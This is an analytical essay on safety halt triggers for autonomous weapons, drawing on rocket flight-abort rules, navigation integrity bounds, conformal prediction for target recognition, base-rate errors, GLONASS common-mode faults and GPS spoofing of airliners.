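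The older rules, in part 417 of the regulations, dealt with this by setting a deadline. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Overflight gate analysis* (2010) required the operator to calculate the shortest powered flight time in which the rocket could go from its normal path to a state where its debris would threaten a protected area. This data-loss flight time varied with the stage of the flight. If tracking failed and did not return, the Code's *Launch safety rules* (2008) required the safety system to end the flight before that time ran out.

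Part 450, which replaced those rules, keeps the principle but gives operators more choice of method. Its *Safety Requirements* in the eCFR require an abort if tracking data are invalid and further flight could violate a safety limit. Operators must also allow for the delay before the safety system acts.

Under the FAA's guidance, engineers calculate the countdown by simulating malfunctions that begin in normal flight. They discard those in which the rocket breaks up before reaching the boundary. For the rest, they record how long the rocket takes to get there, and the shortest time sets the countdown. Operators usually round down, so if the simulations gave 7.4, 9.1 and 12 seconds, the countdown would be 7 seconds.

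The countdown should also outlast ordinary interruptions. Under the guidance, operators should find how long it takes for lost data to return, with 99 per cent confidence. If that is 9 seconds, a 7-second countdown would destroy too many healthy rockets, and the operator has to refine the analysis, move the safety limits or change the mission. A rocket that had already left its normal path when the data stopped gets much less time. If it could still complete a useful mission, the simplest method allows only as long as the signal normally takes to return, usually a second or less. If a useful mission is no longer possible, the operator should end the flight immediately, unless debris would then fall on people.

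A weapon could start a similar countdown when it can no longer compute a valid protection level. The countdown would equal the shortest time in which a malfunction could carry the weapon from its planned path to one that would end outside the alert limit. Waiting does little harm with a healthy rocket, because it goes on to orbit, but a munition that keeps flying explodes. The munition therefore has to halt if the countdown is still running at the last decision point.

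The launch rules also address checks that share sensors with the guidance system. Part 417 required an independent tracking source to validate data from a rocket's own guidance system before operators could use the data in deciding whether to end the flight (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). Part 450 requires operators to include failed aborts in their risk calculations, so if an abort system fails one time in 100, that case still counts toward the risk to the public.

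When a person makes the decision, their reaction time is usually the longest delay and one of the least certain. The FAA notes that safety officers typically take longer to react when the rocket looked normal until it failed, and recommends measuring their reactions in simulated malfunctions. An operator supervising a drone through hours of uneventful flight would probably be slow for the same reason, so a reaction time measured in a drill where they expect a fault would be too short to use in the inequality.

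The precedent has limits because launch operators plan each flight for months, can keep people out of the most dangerous areas, and rarely have an enemy trying to cut off their data.

### When halting is more dangerous

Part 450 also requires operators to design their limits to avoid any abort that would put the public at more risk than letting the rocket fly on. The older rules applied this principle to rockets that had to pass over towns by letting the operator draw a "hold-and-resume gate" around a populated area. If the rocket was flying erratically, the safety crew had to end the flight before it reached the gate. Once the rocket was inside, the usual termination rules did not apply until it came out.

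A defensive interceptor poses the same problem. Suppose it is on its way to a missile that would kill ten people on average, and its navigation check fails. The fault has reduced its chance of a hit from 80 to 50 per cent and created a 1 per cent chance that it will fall on a nearby district and kill five people. If it continues, the expected number of deaths is

0.5 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 5.05

If the interceptor destroys itself harmlessly, the expected number of deaths is 10. A trigger that always halted it after a failed check would therefore result in about five more deaths on average. Halting would be better only if the interceptor threatened many more people, for example if it had more than a 10 per cent chance of killing fifty. The inequality shows whether the interceptor can halt in time, but deciding whether it should halt also requires this comparison.

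A designer can avoid much of the problem by checking before launch. In one version of Raytheon's scheme, the launching platform runs the integrity check. If the munition fails, the platform does not launch it, reports the reason to the operator, and may select another. For an interceptor, that delay may be only a few seconds, so the check can be strict at this stage. After launch, the default could be to continue unless the interceptor has become the greater danger.

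Such an exception would be easy to abuse, because a commander can describe almost any attack as protecting somebody. A strike on a rocket launcher that might fire tomorrow protects people, but if the strike is halted, there is usually time to send another weapon. The exception should apply only when a specific threat is already on its way and a halt would leave no time for another attempt.

### Regaining permission to engage

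A weapon that has halted without destroying itself may later regain its position fix or data link. The directive's rule, to terminate or ask the operator, doesn't specify what evidence the weapon needs before it may engage again. In a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposed that permission should narrow immediately but return slowly.

Oktenli uses "permission state" to mean the actions that the software may carry out without fresh human input. In his main example, a loitering munition loses its data link, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and its sensors degrade. The software correctly withdraws permission to engage. Then one clean position update arrives, or the link returns for a moment. If the software restores permission as soon as a reading crosses back over the threshold, an enemy who pauses the interference can influence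 when the weapon may fire. Raytheon's procedure has this weakness because one passing check at the end is enough.

Even without an enemy, a single threshold can make permission switch on and off repeatedly, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". With an alert limit of 25 metres, a protection level that alternates between 24 and 26 metres would switch permission at every reading. Thermostats avoid this with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. A weapon might lose permission when its protection level rises above 25 metres and regain it only after the level has stayed below 20 metres for ten seconds.

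His proposal has four parts:

- Before fielding, designers state what evidence each action requires, from navigating and tracking to engaging, so that lawyers and commanders can review it.
- Any failure of a mandatory condition removes permission at once. To restore it, the weapon needs evidence that persists, independent confirmation, fresh input from an operator, or a combination of these.
- Restored permission remains tied to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, navigation solution or software version changes before the weapon acts, the old permission lapses.
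- Testers attack the recovery rule itself and plot the weapon's permission over time, to see whether it falls when it should and whether it returns too early.

According to Oktenli, a Pentagon testing manual already calls for trials under electronic attack and in degraded states, but it does not make the permission state over time a standard measurement.

He doesn't set one recovery period for all weapons, saying that a short-range defensive system under mass attack needs a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians. That is reasonable, but somebody still has to choose a period for each weapon, and repeated checks can be weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a faulty sensor passes a single check one time in ten. If the checks were independent, it would pass five in a row only once in 100,000 times. But in the Hong Kong road tests, position errors lasted for minutes, so if the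 first of five checks one second apart missed the fault, the other four often would too. The recovery period therefore has to be long compared with the errors it is meant to rule out, or a sensor that the original fault could not affect has to confirm the recovery.

Recovery must also finish before the weapon's last decision point. At 250 metres per second, a ten-second recovery period covers 2.5 kilometres. A munition that regains a good position fix two kilometres before that point cannot requalify in time and has to halt, even if everything is working again.

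### The sanctuary objection

If an enemy learns that weapons stop engaging when their evidence degrades, it can jam continuously and turn the surrounding area into a sanctuary. Oktenli raises this objection and replies that the enemy is already attacking sensors and communications. He argues that leaving a weapon with full authority does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission".

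He would reduce this drawback by having planners define in advance what a degraded weapon may still do. It might lose permission to attack but still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a set area. Or it could keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, but need outside confirmation for others. Jamming would then remove only the permissions that depended on satellite navigation.

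This is a good answer to anyone who would let the weapon fire regardless, but an enemy who can degrade all the relevant sensors at once still gains a sanctuary from that weapon. Oktenli does not estimate how often this would happen. The attacker may have to find the jammer first, use a different weapon or let the target go. Fog and smoke have long protected targets in the same way from crews who had to see what they were attacking.

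## Identity: whether a recogniser can have a protection level

On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on a hilltop north of Kandahar, Afghanistan. An air controller on the ground had called for a strike on Taliban fighters across a river, but the bomb landed among American special forces and their Afghan allies, killing three Americans. The Pentagon first reported five Afghan deaths (*Defense Department Report, December 5*), but Afghan survivors and officials later put the number at about 25.

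The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* reports the cause, quoting unnamed defence officials who spoke the following March, before the inquiry had finished. The controller changed the batteries in his GPS unit and did not re-enter the target's coordinates. After a battery change the unit displayed its own location, and he radioed those coordinates to the bomber.

If that account is right, every device worked. The GPS unit gave its own position correctly, and the bomb flew to the coordinates it had received. A protection level for either would have been small and valid. The mistake was to treat the unit's coordinates as those of the Taliban position. This could be called a very large target location error, but its size depended only on where the controller was standing.

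Target-recognition software can make the same kind of mistake without any human error. Unlike a position error, mistaking a bus for a tank cannot be measured in metres, so it has no smaller version that an operation could tolerate.

### Protection levels from a camera

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless applies the aviation method to cameras and neural networks. It derives protection levels for an aircraft that works out its position from camera images of the runway. A neural network finds known points in the image, such as the runway's four corners, and estimates how uncertain each one is. A solver then searches for the aircraft position and orientation that would put the points where the network found them.

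There are six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. Each point supplies two measurements, one horizontal and one vertical, so four corners give eight measurements and leave two to spare. A fault here is a point in the wrong place, for instance because the network has mistaken some other marking for a corner. The check is the residual-based test, applied to pixels instead of satellite ranges, and the protection level has two parts:

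PL = g·λ + k·σ

The first part covers an undetected fault. g is the distance the worst fault moves the position per unit of misfit it causes, and λ is the largest misfit the test could miss with the permitted probability. The second part covers ordinary noise, where σ is the standard deviation and k is a multiplier that depends on the permitted risk.

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues simulated a camera 1 kilometre from a runway 3 kilometres long and 50 metres wide, with noise of one pixel and a permitted integrity risk of 10⁻⁵. The bound on distance along the approach was more than 400 metres with four points and about 32 metres with 20. The four-point bound is so large because, seen from straight ahead, moving forward changes the image in almost the same way as tilting the nose. At 2 kilometres with four points, an outside source for the aircraft's orientation cut the bound from over 700 metres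 to under 140.

These results depend on an assumed fault probability of 10⁻⁴ per point. Satellite operators have years of records to support such a figure, but Beyer Bruvik and colleagues say that no comparable record exists for neural networks that locate points. With four corners, the method can monitor only one fault at a time. If the network misplaced one point in a hundred, two or more would be wrong in about 6 images in 10,000. That is sixty times the whole risk budget, so no protection level would exist. The calculation also treats the points as independent, but a network that mistakes the edge of the runway will probably misplace the corners at both ends of it.

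The method also makes a more basic assumption, that the runway in the image is the right one. Suppose the airport has two parallel runways of the same size, 300 metres apart, and the network finds the corners of the wrong one. All the points fit perfectly, so the test passes, but the computed position is 300 metres to one side of the true one. The method bounds the error in the aircraft's position only if the object in the image has been correctly identified.

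A weapon attacking a bridge might be able to use the method as it stands, since planners can survey the bridge's shape and location beforehand. For a vehicle, they can survey only the shape. A designer could still fit the points to the known shape of a tank and reject the object if the misfit were large, which would exclude some buses. But a pass would show only that the object has a tank's proportions at the points the network detects, and a decoy builder would get those same points right.

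### Wrong integers and wrong landmarks

Navigation engineers already deal with errors that come in whole steps. For very precise positioning, a receiver tracks the satellite's carrier wave, which has a wavelength of about 19 centimetres on the main civil GPS frequency. The receiver can measure where it is within a cycle, but not how many whole cycles lie between it and the satellite. It has to estimate that number and choose an integer, in the simplest case by rounding to the nearest one. If the unrounded estimate has a standard deviation of s cycles, the probability of choosing wrongly is 2Q(0.5/s). That is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ when s is 0.1, and more than 1 per cent when s is 0.2.

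Robots that navigate by lidar, a scanning laser, must similarly decide which post or tree trunk on a map matches each one they detect. Suppose two posts stand 2 metres apart and the robot matches each detection to the nearer one. If the detections scatter around their predicted positions with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the robot will pick the wrong post about once in 2,300 detections. With posts 4 metres apart, the probability falls below one in ten billion. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues mention that researchers have already extended integrity monitoring to problems including lidar matching.

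So a risk budget can include errors that are wrong choices from a list. Engineers can do this because they know all the alternatives and can calculate from the noise model how often one will be mistaken for another. They can also convert the mistake into metres, since one wrong cycle makes one range wrong by 19 centimetres. A designer of recognisers has no complete list of the vehicles on a road, no noise model for how a bus comes to look like a tank, and no way to convert that mistake into metres.

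*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the weapon's problem. It proposes tracking vehicles in road tunnels, where satellite signals do not reach, with cameras and an optical fibre that senses vibration along the road. The fibre follows movement continuously but cannot tell one car from another, while the cameras recognise cars but see only short stretches. If the software swaps the identities of two cars driving side by side, both tracks stay smooth and every position may be accurate, but each track is assigned to the wrong car.

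Saad Saoud and colleagues therefore treat identity as a separate condition. Their system would report normal service only if the error bound is within the alert limit and the other checks pass. If the vehicle's identity is in doubt, it would keep several possible matches open, widen the bound or declare the service unavailable. The article is a position paper without results, and it leaves open how to calculate the bound. But a munition could face this problem if the tank it was following drove under a bridge alongside a bus and one vehicle came out before the other. Even an accurate track of that vehicle would not justify continuing, because it could be the bus.

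### A set of classes in place of a distance

For a recogniser, the counterpart to the protection level would be the set of classes it cannot exclude at the permitted risk. The counterpart to the alert limit would be the commander's list of classes the weapon may engage in this operation.

| In navigation | For a recogniser |
|---|---|
| Protection level, in metres | The set of classes that the evidence cannot exclude |
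| Alert limit, in metres | The list of classes that the weapon may engage |
| Use the position if the protection level is below the alert limit | Engage if every class in the set is on the list |
| Infinite protection level | A set that contains every class |

If the set is {tank, armoured personnel carrier} and both are on the list, the weapon may continue even though it cannot tell which of the two it sees. If the set is {tank, bus}, the weapon halts, even if the tank is far more likely. As with the alert limit, the list can be kept outside the recogniser, so a commander can shorten it without retraining the recogniser.

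This rule has some support in decision theory. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) consider someone who must act on such a set, knowing only that it contains the true class with a stated probability. They prove that a cautious decision-maker should choose the action whose worst outcome over the classes in the set is best. Suppose hitting a tank is worth 10, halting 5 and hitting a bus 0. With the set {tank}, engaging is worth 10, so the weapon engages. With {tank, bus}, engaging is worth 0 at worst, so it halts.

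The same calculation shows that the rule "halt unless every class may be engaged" follows from the theory only when halting is reasonably safe. If an interceptor cannot rule out either an incoming missile or an airliner, the choice with the least harmful worst case depends on how many people each mistake would kill.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set also gives no figure for the risk attached to each label. A bus that the recogniser almost excluded counts as much as one that is as likely as the tank. This may be the right kind of caution for a decision to use lethal force, but it will cause many halts that a human observer would call unnecessary.

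### Computing the set by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method, developed since the late 1990s, for turning the output of almost any recogniser into a set of possible classes. It needs a calibration collection of images with known classes that the recogniser was not trained on. For each new image and each possible class, it tests whether the image would be unusual for a member of that class.

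Suppose a recogniser gives an object a score of 0.85 for tank, 0.12 for bus and 0.03 for truck. Many systems would report a tank. A conformal method would count how many of, say, 999 calibration images of real buses had a bus score of 0.12 or lower. If 30 did, the share including the new object is 31 in 1,000, or 3.1 per cent, which is called the p-value for bus. If 4 of 999 real trucks had a truck score of 0.03 or lower, the p-value for truck is 0.5 per cent. The p-value for tank might be 40 per cent.

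The method keeps every class whose p-value exceeds the permitted risk. At a permitted risk of 5 per cent, the set is {tank} and the weapon may engage. At 1 per cent, the set is {tank, bus} and the weapon halts. Bus stays in the second set because 3 per cent of real buses look no more like buses than this object does, even though the score of 0.85 looked fairly convincing.

The guarantee requires only exchangeability, meaning that the new object and the calibration images were equally likely to have arrived in any order. If this holds, the set omits the true class no more often than the permitted risk, even if the recogniser is poor and its scores are badly scaled. A poor recogniser produces larger sets, just as poor satellite geometry produces a larger protection level.

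*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls the basic guarantee marginal coverage, because it is an average over all objects. That is too weak for a weapon. If 990 of every 1,000 vehicles are trucks and 10 are buses, a method that always included the correct label for trucks and never included it for buses would still be right 99 per cent of the time. Calibrating each class separately, as in the example, avoids this by guaranteeing that at most 1 per cent of buses will have "bus" missing from their set. Since the weapon engages only if every class in the set is on the list, it will engage at most 1 per cent of the buses it examines.

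The number of calibration images limits how small the permitted risk can be. With 999 bus images, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 1,000. With only 500, "bus" could never leave the set at a permitted risk of 1 in 1,000, and the weapon would halt every time. A conformal bound on a distance behaves the same way. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026), on robots that map their surroundings, adds an infinite error to the list of calibration errors, so a list that is too short yields an infinite bound. This suits a halt trigger, because too little calibration data leads to a halt.

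A programmer could easily mishandle an object that is strange for every class, which produces an empty set. Software that applied the rule literally would engage, because an empty set contains no class that is missing from the commander's list. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, treat an empty set as a rejection for novelty, meaning that the object resembles nothing in the data, and a set with two classes as a rejection for ambiguity. A weapon should halt in both cases, but an operator might want to know which it was.

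Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also work out how often the method is wrong when it does give a single answer. For a choice between two classes, such as military and civilian, the error rate among single answers is

(ε − P(empty)) / P(single)

where ε is the permitted risk, P(empty) is the share of empty sets and P(single) is the share of sets with exactly one class. Suppose the permitted risk is 1 per cent, a fifth of the sets contain one class, and the rest contain both. A set with both classes is always right, so all the errors fall among the single answers, and 5 per cent of those are wrong. The weapon acts only on single answers, so a buyer who read "99 per cent guaranteed" would be wrong about its engagements by a factor of five.

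Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used incorrect or only approximately correct versions of this error rate. They add that a recogniser with a fixed calibration collection needs a further allowance, because the collection may happen to be unusually easy.

### Selective classification

A more direct approach is selective classification, in which the recogniser names a class only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1957 and 1970. For neural networks, Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to set the threshold so that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a chosen level with high probability, as *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) recounts.

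Suppose 600 of 1,000 test images pass a threshold, and the recogniser gets 3 of those 600 wrong. The observed error rate is 0.5 per cent, but a count that low could be luck. A tester who wanted 95 per cent confidence could certify only that the true error rate is below about 1.3 per cent. If the tester had tried several thresholds and kept the best, that limit would have to be higher.

This guarantee covers the answers on which the weapon acts, which are what a commander cares about. But it holds only for the mixture of objects in the test. If half the test images were tanks and the weapon flies over a road where almost everything is civilian, the 1.3 per cent no longer applies. The class-by-class conformal guarantee still holds when the mixture changes, because it limits the share of buses that the weapon engages, however many buses there are. Neither guarantee holds if the appearance of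 the buses changes. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026), which applies selective prediction to driver monitoring, warns that models can perform well on average and still fail on atypical groups or shifted data.

### Results on military vehicles

There appears to be no published test of conformal prediction on military targets. Recent results on ordinary recognisers suggest that its exchangeability assumption would be hard to satisfy.

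Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, studied vehicle recognition in synthetic aperture radar images, which are formed from radar echoes. On MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten vehicle types that researchers have used for more than 25 years, his network named the right vehicle 99.1 per cent of the time. He then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested the network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. It was still right 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The ground evidently differs enough between vehicle types for the network to identify most vehicles from it alone.

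Researchers have known about this flaw in MSTAR for two decades, but Shaya also found it in a newer collection, which has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. He trained the network on two simple scenes. Its accuracy was 96.8 per cent on further images from those scenes and 22.8 per cent on three cluttered ones. Showing it only the vehicle raised its accuracy on the cluttered scenes to 30.8 per cent, so the new backgrounds had been misleading it. A network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better.

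A designer who calibrated conformal sets on the first two scenes would have obtained small sets and an impressive guarantee, but the guarantee would not have applied to the other three scenes. The weapon would have had no indication of this unless the images were strange enough to produce empty sets.

Shaya also tested gaps in the reference library. Radar images change with the radar's downward viewing angle, so he gave the network examples of 30 vehicle types at the test angle and examples of the other ten only at an angle 45 degrees away. It recognised those ten 9 per cent of the time and labelled 89.5 per cent of their images as one of the 30 types. Its recognition rate had been higher, at 22.4 per cent, when it had no examples of any type at the test angle, so the more complete library made the missing vehicles harder to recognise.

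His remedy resembles what an aircraft receiver does with satellite geometry. The weapon can determine its viewing angle, and its designers know which angles the library covers for each class. If the nearest example of any class is too far away in angle, the system should refer the decision to an analyst. A weapon operating without an analyst would halt instead. A planner could run this check before launch, much as an airline predicts its protection level before take-off. The check covers only the conditions that the designers thought to record, which may not include mud or a new coat of paint.

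Camera-based recognition is not obviously more advanced. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on a new, non-public military dataset. It includes T-72 tanks, artillery, cars and vans, filmed from drones and from the ground in France and Norway. The best detector came close to an average precision of 30 per cent, a score that penalises both missed objects and false detections. None of the detectors had been trained on military images, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training remains essential.

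They merged civilian and military vehicles into a single class because detectors trained on civilian data have no class for a tank. That was sensible for their purpose, but their results therefore do not show how well a detector can tell a tank from a car, which is the distinction a halt trigger depends on.

### Classes that are not on the list

A conformal set can contain only classes for which the designers had examples. If nobody photographed a particular kind of ambulance, "ambulance" cannot be in the set, and the recogniser must either reject the object as unfamiliar or misclassify it. Many recognisers tend to misclassify it because their scores must add up to one, even when the vehicle resembles nothing in the library and every available class is wrong.

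In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026), one standard classifier mistook 16 per cent of the unknown birds in a set of images for species it knew. Among the unknown birds to which it had given a confidence of 0.9 or more, the figure was 44 per cent. A high confidence threshold is therefore weak protection against an unfamiliar object that looks like a familiar one.

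An aircraft receiver subtracts the probability of unmonitored faults from its risk budget. Applied to a recogniser, that rule would subtract the probability that the next object belongs to no class in the library. If 2 per cent of the vehicles in a district are of unlisted types, and the permitted risk is 1 in 1,000 per vehicle, the risk from unlisted types alone is twenty times the budget. No set of classes would then be a valid bound. A designer could allow for a novelty test that catches most unlisted vehicles, but would have to show how many it misses, using vehicles new to the recogniser.

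### One military truck in a hundred

Suppose a recogniser works as well in the field as in the laboratory, detecting 99 per cent of military trucks and raising a false alarm on 1 per cent of civilian ones. If a road carries one military truck for every hundred civilian ones, then for each military truck the recogniser makes on average 0.99 correct declarations and 100 × 0.01 = 1 false one, so about half of its declarations are wrong.

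The next table repeats the calculation for other roads, with the same recogniser throughout.

| Civilian trucks for each military truck | Correct declarations | False declarations | Share of declarations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 10 | 91% |

To keep wrong declarations below 1 in 1,000 of all declarations on the third road, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000. Two independent checks with the same error rates would cut the share of declarations that are wrong from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, but the same camera will probably misidentify a civilian truck with a canvas cover and dull green paint on both checks.

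An aircraft receiver computes its satellite geometry from the broadcast orbits, but a recogniser has no equivalent source for the ratio of military to civilian trucks on a road. That ratio differs between day and night and can change within minutes when a convoy arrives or refugees start to leave.

A weapon could try to estimate the ratio from its own declarations. Out of 1,000 trucks on the third road, it would declare about 20 military on average, compared with about 10 on a road with no military trucks. That difference is large enough to notice, though random variation makes it less clear. However, if the false-alarm rate in this district were 2 per cent instead of 1, a purely civilian road would also produce about 20 declarations. The estimate therefore requires a very accurate false-alarm rate for this particular place, and Shaya's results show how much a recogniser's performance can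 change from one scene to the next.

A planner is safer assuming an unfavourable ratio and having the weapon halt if that makes the risk too high. In the example, a planner who could not rule out a ratio of 1 to 100 would have to treat each declaration as no more likely to be right than wrong. The weapon might still be usable on a closed military road, where the ratio is far more favourable, but that decision would depend on intelligence about the road, which may be out of date.

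NATO's standard for combining identification data, STANAG 4162, also uses Bayes' theorem, the rule behind this table. It combines evidence such as transponder replies and flight behaviour into a probability for each possible identity, so it is a precedent for attaching explicit probabilities to identity. It still has the base-rate problem, because any such calculation starts from a prior probability for each identity, which someone has to supply.

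### When the class is right and the attack is wrong

Even a perfect recogniser would establish only what type of object something is. MSTAR's ten classes include the D7 bulldozer and the ZIL-131, an army truck that civilians also drive. Correctly identifying a D7 does not show whether it belongs to an engineer battalion or a building firm.

Trumbull's article for the Lieber Institute distinguishes objects that are military by their nature, such as tanks, from those that are lawful targets only because of their location, purpose or use, such as bridges and mobile phone towers. Objects of the second kind can stop being lawful targets when circumstances change. A list of classes that the weapon may engage works fairly well for tanks, but for bridges it would need an entry like "bridge that the enemy is using", which a recogniser cannot learn from the appearance of bridges.

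More sensors would not always help. A bus carrying soldiers and a bus carrying schoolchildren may look identical from above, on radar and in infrared. If two situations produce the same readings, no calculation on those readings can tell them apart. A properly calibrated set would contain both, so the weapon would halt at every bus.

Surrender is harder, because it can change the status of even a plainly military object such as a tank. Training a recogniser to detect white flags and raised hands would be worthwhile, but a crew may surrender by radio or raise their hands behind a wall. The recogniser would then miss the surrender while still correctly identifying the tank, whatever confidence level the designer required.

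A commander can judge some of these things from other information, such as an intercepted message or a report from troops nearby. The judgment then has to reach the weapon, and it becomes less reliable on the way. Saad Saoud and colleagues would give every position in their tunnel an expiry time, after which the vehicle must no longer rely on it. A weapon could treat permission to attack a bridge in the same way and halt if the permission was not renewed within, say, twenty minutes. Its sensors still could not detect that the enemy had stopped using the bridge, but the weapon could no longer attack on the basis of a judgment made the day before.

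## Faults that all sensors share, and faults an enemy chooses

Every consistency check, including solution separation, assumes that the measurements never all fail together in the same direction. If they do, they agree as closely as healthy measurements would.

### Narrow and wide faults

*Advanced RAIM* calls a fault narrow if it strikes satellites independently, as when one satellite's clock drifts while the others stay accurate. A common fault, which navigation papers call a wide fault, has a single cause that affects two or more satellites of the same constellation. In the worst case, the errors exactly match those that a shift in the user's position would produce, so the measurements fit a wrong position perfectly.

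The ARAIM Technical Subgroup lists several possible causes of shared faults. Control software might contain a wrong value for the speed of light, or a ground system might send corrupted data to several satellites. Controllers also predict the Earth's rotation, and a bad prediction would rotate every computed orbit relative to the ground.

*Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* (Walter, Blanch and colleagues, 2019) notes that receivers using existing RAIM have for over 20 years taken the probability of a fault across all of GPS to be zero. *Efficient Monitoring of Constellation Clock Offset Faults in Advanced RAIM* (Blanch and Walter, 2026) reports that the draft standards for Advanced RAIM set the probability of a constellation-wide fault at 10⁻⁸ for GPS and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for Galileo. The Galileo figure is 2,000 times a risk budget of 10⁻⁷, so a receiver has to check Galileo against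 another constellation.

That comparison assumes that two constellations will not fail together. Walter and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because different governments built the constellations and run them separately. The only shared input that could cause errors in all of them is the prediction of the Earth's rotation. Day-to-day changes in the true values have never shifted positions on the ground by more than about 25 centimetres, so an error of several metres would be easy to spot.

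### When all of GLONASS was wrong

GLONASS, Russia's counterpart to GPS, has had two faults since the start of 2009 that each affected more than one satellite. One arose when controllers switched the satellites to a new clock reference one after another, so some were using the old reference while others used the new one.

The other began on 1 April 2014, when every GLONASS satellite started to broadcast a false position for itself. Beutler, Dach and colleagues, in *GLONASS in April, What Went Wrong*, found errors of up to 200 kilometres in each coordinate. Two satellites recovered after an hour and the last after about ten. Van Diggelen (2014) points out in *How GLONASS Failed for 11 Hours and Multi-GNSS Survived* that no satellite broadcast a flag marking itself as unhealthy during that time.

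The false orbits were physically plausible. Beutler and colleagues fitted a model of orbital motion to them, and it matched to about half a metre, as well as it does for correct data. The errors amounted to rotating the whole constellation by half a degree about an axis through the Earth's centre. If all the satellites rotate together, their distances to a receiver that rotates with them stay the same. A receiver using only GLONASS could therefore find a position that nearly fitted its measurements but was up to 56 kilometres from its true location. Van Diggelen shows an error of 50 kilometres at Harwich, England.

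The satellites deviated from a perfect rotation by about 70 metres, so a sensitive check might have detected a problem. Once the first two satellites had recovered, their data also conflicted with the rest. But at the start, the misfit was hundreds of times smaller than the position error.

Some receivers that also used GPS still failed. In a network in and around Switzerland, about 40 per cent of some 60 receivers lost both constellations, and staff had to reset them by hand. A receiver in Seoul gave positions up to 10 kilometres off. Van Diggelen, who worked for the chipmaker Broadcom, says that consumer devices with BeiDou as a third constellation kept working normally. When two constellations disagree, as with the readings of 0 and 10, the receiver can't tell which is wrong, but a third constellation can make it possible to identify the faulty one.

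Walter and colleagues estimate from these two events, each about ten hours long, that GLONASS has about a 3 × 10⁻⁴ chance of being in a common fault at any given moment.

### Four sensors with a shared fault

The four sensors on a line had a protection level of 14.9 metres at a permitted risk of 10⁻⁷. Suppose now that all four rely on the same map, and that with a prior of 10⁻⁴ a map error shifts every reading by the same unknown amount. The check can't detect this, so the common fault adds its whole prior to the equation:

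2Q(PL/2.5) + 4 × 10⁻⁵ × Q((PL − 6.80)/2.89) + 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

No value of PL solves this, because the left side never falls below 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the permitted risk. Raising the bound from 15 metres to one kilometre would cover a map error of 50 metres, but not one of two kilometres.

Adding more sensors does not help if they all rely on the same faulty map. Navigation satellites can have the same problem. In *Impact of Cascading Faults on Mega-Constellation-Augmented GNSS PPP Integrity*, Racelis and Joerger simulate adding 1,584 low-orbit satellites, modelled on SpaceX's Starlink, to 54 GPS and Galileo satellites. The new satellites work out their own positions from GPS and Galileo, so a fault there can spread to all of them. A designer who treated them as an independent constellation would overestimate the redundancy.

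The designer can get a finite bound again if more can be learned about the fault. The protection level would be 15.0 metres if there were evidence that the fault's prior was only 10⁻⁸, and about the same if the prior stayed at 10⁻⁴ but the map could not be wrong by more than 5 metres. Blanch and Walter use this kind of knowledge for clock-reference faults like the earlier GLONASS fault. Such a fault can split 14 satellites into two groups in 8,191 ways, but all of them are far less harmful than an arbitrary fault. In one example, the standard deviation that sets the alarm threshold for the north coordinate fell from 32 metres to 5.9 metres.

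The other remedy is a fifth sensor that doesn't use the map. If it is as accurate and reliable as the others, the protection level is about 37 metres. The bound is loose because only one sensor can reveal an error in the map.

### False signals that agree

Spoofing broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals that lead a receiver to compute a wrong position, whereas jamming only blocks the real ones. If the false signals all correspond to one false position, they act as a fault common to all the measurements. The measurements still agree with one another, so RAIM raises no alarm, however far the false position is from the true one. The protection level may also be small, since it depends on the apparent satellite geometry and the assumed noise.

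RAIM can still detect some deception, because a mixture of true and false signals will often disagree, as will a false GPS position and a true Galileo one. But the argument that constellations fail independently concerns their control centres, and an enemy near the receiver need not interfere with those, because the signals of all the constellations arrive at the same antenna. Blanch and Walter reproduce draft default values that include probabilities for satellite and constellation faults, but none for deception. They expect the standards to remain in use for decades and to change very slowly.

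### What spoofing did to airliners

Airlines have encountered many false signals since 2023. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, engineers and officials, gives an average of 300 spoofed flights a day in the first half of 2024 and 1,500 a day by that summer.

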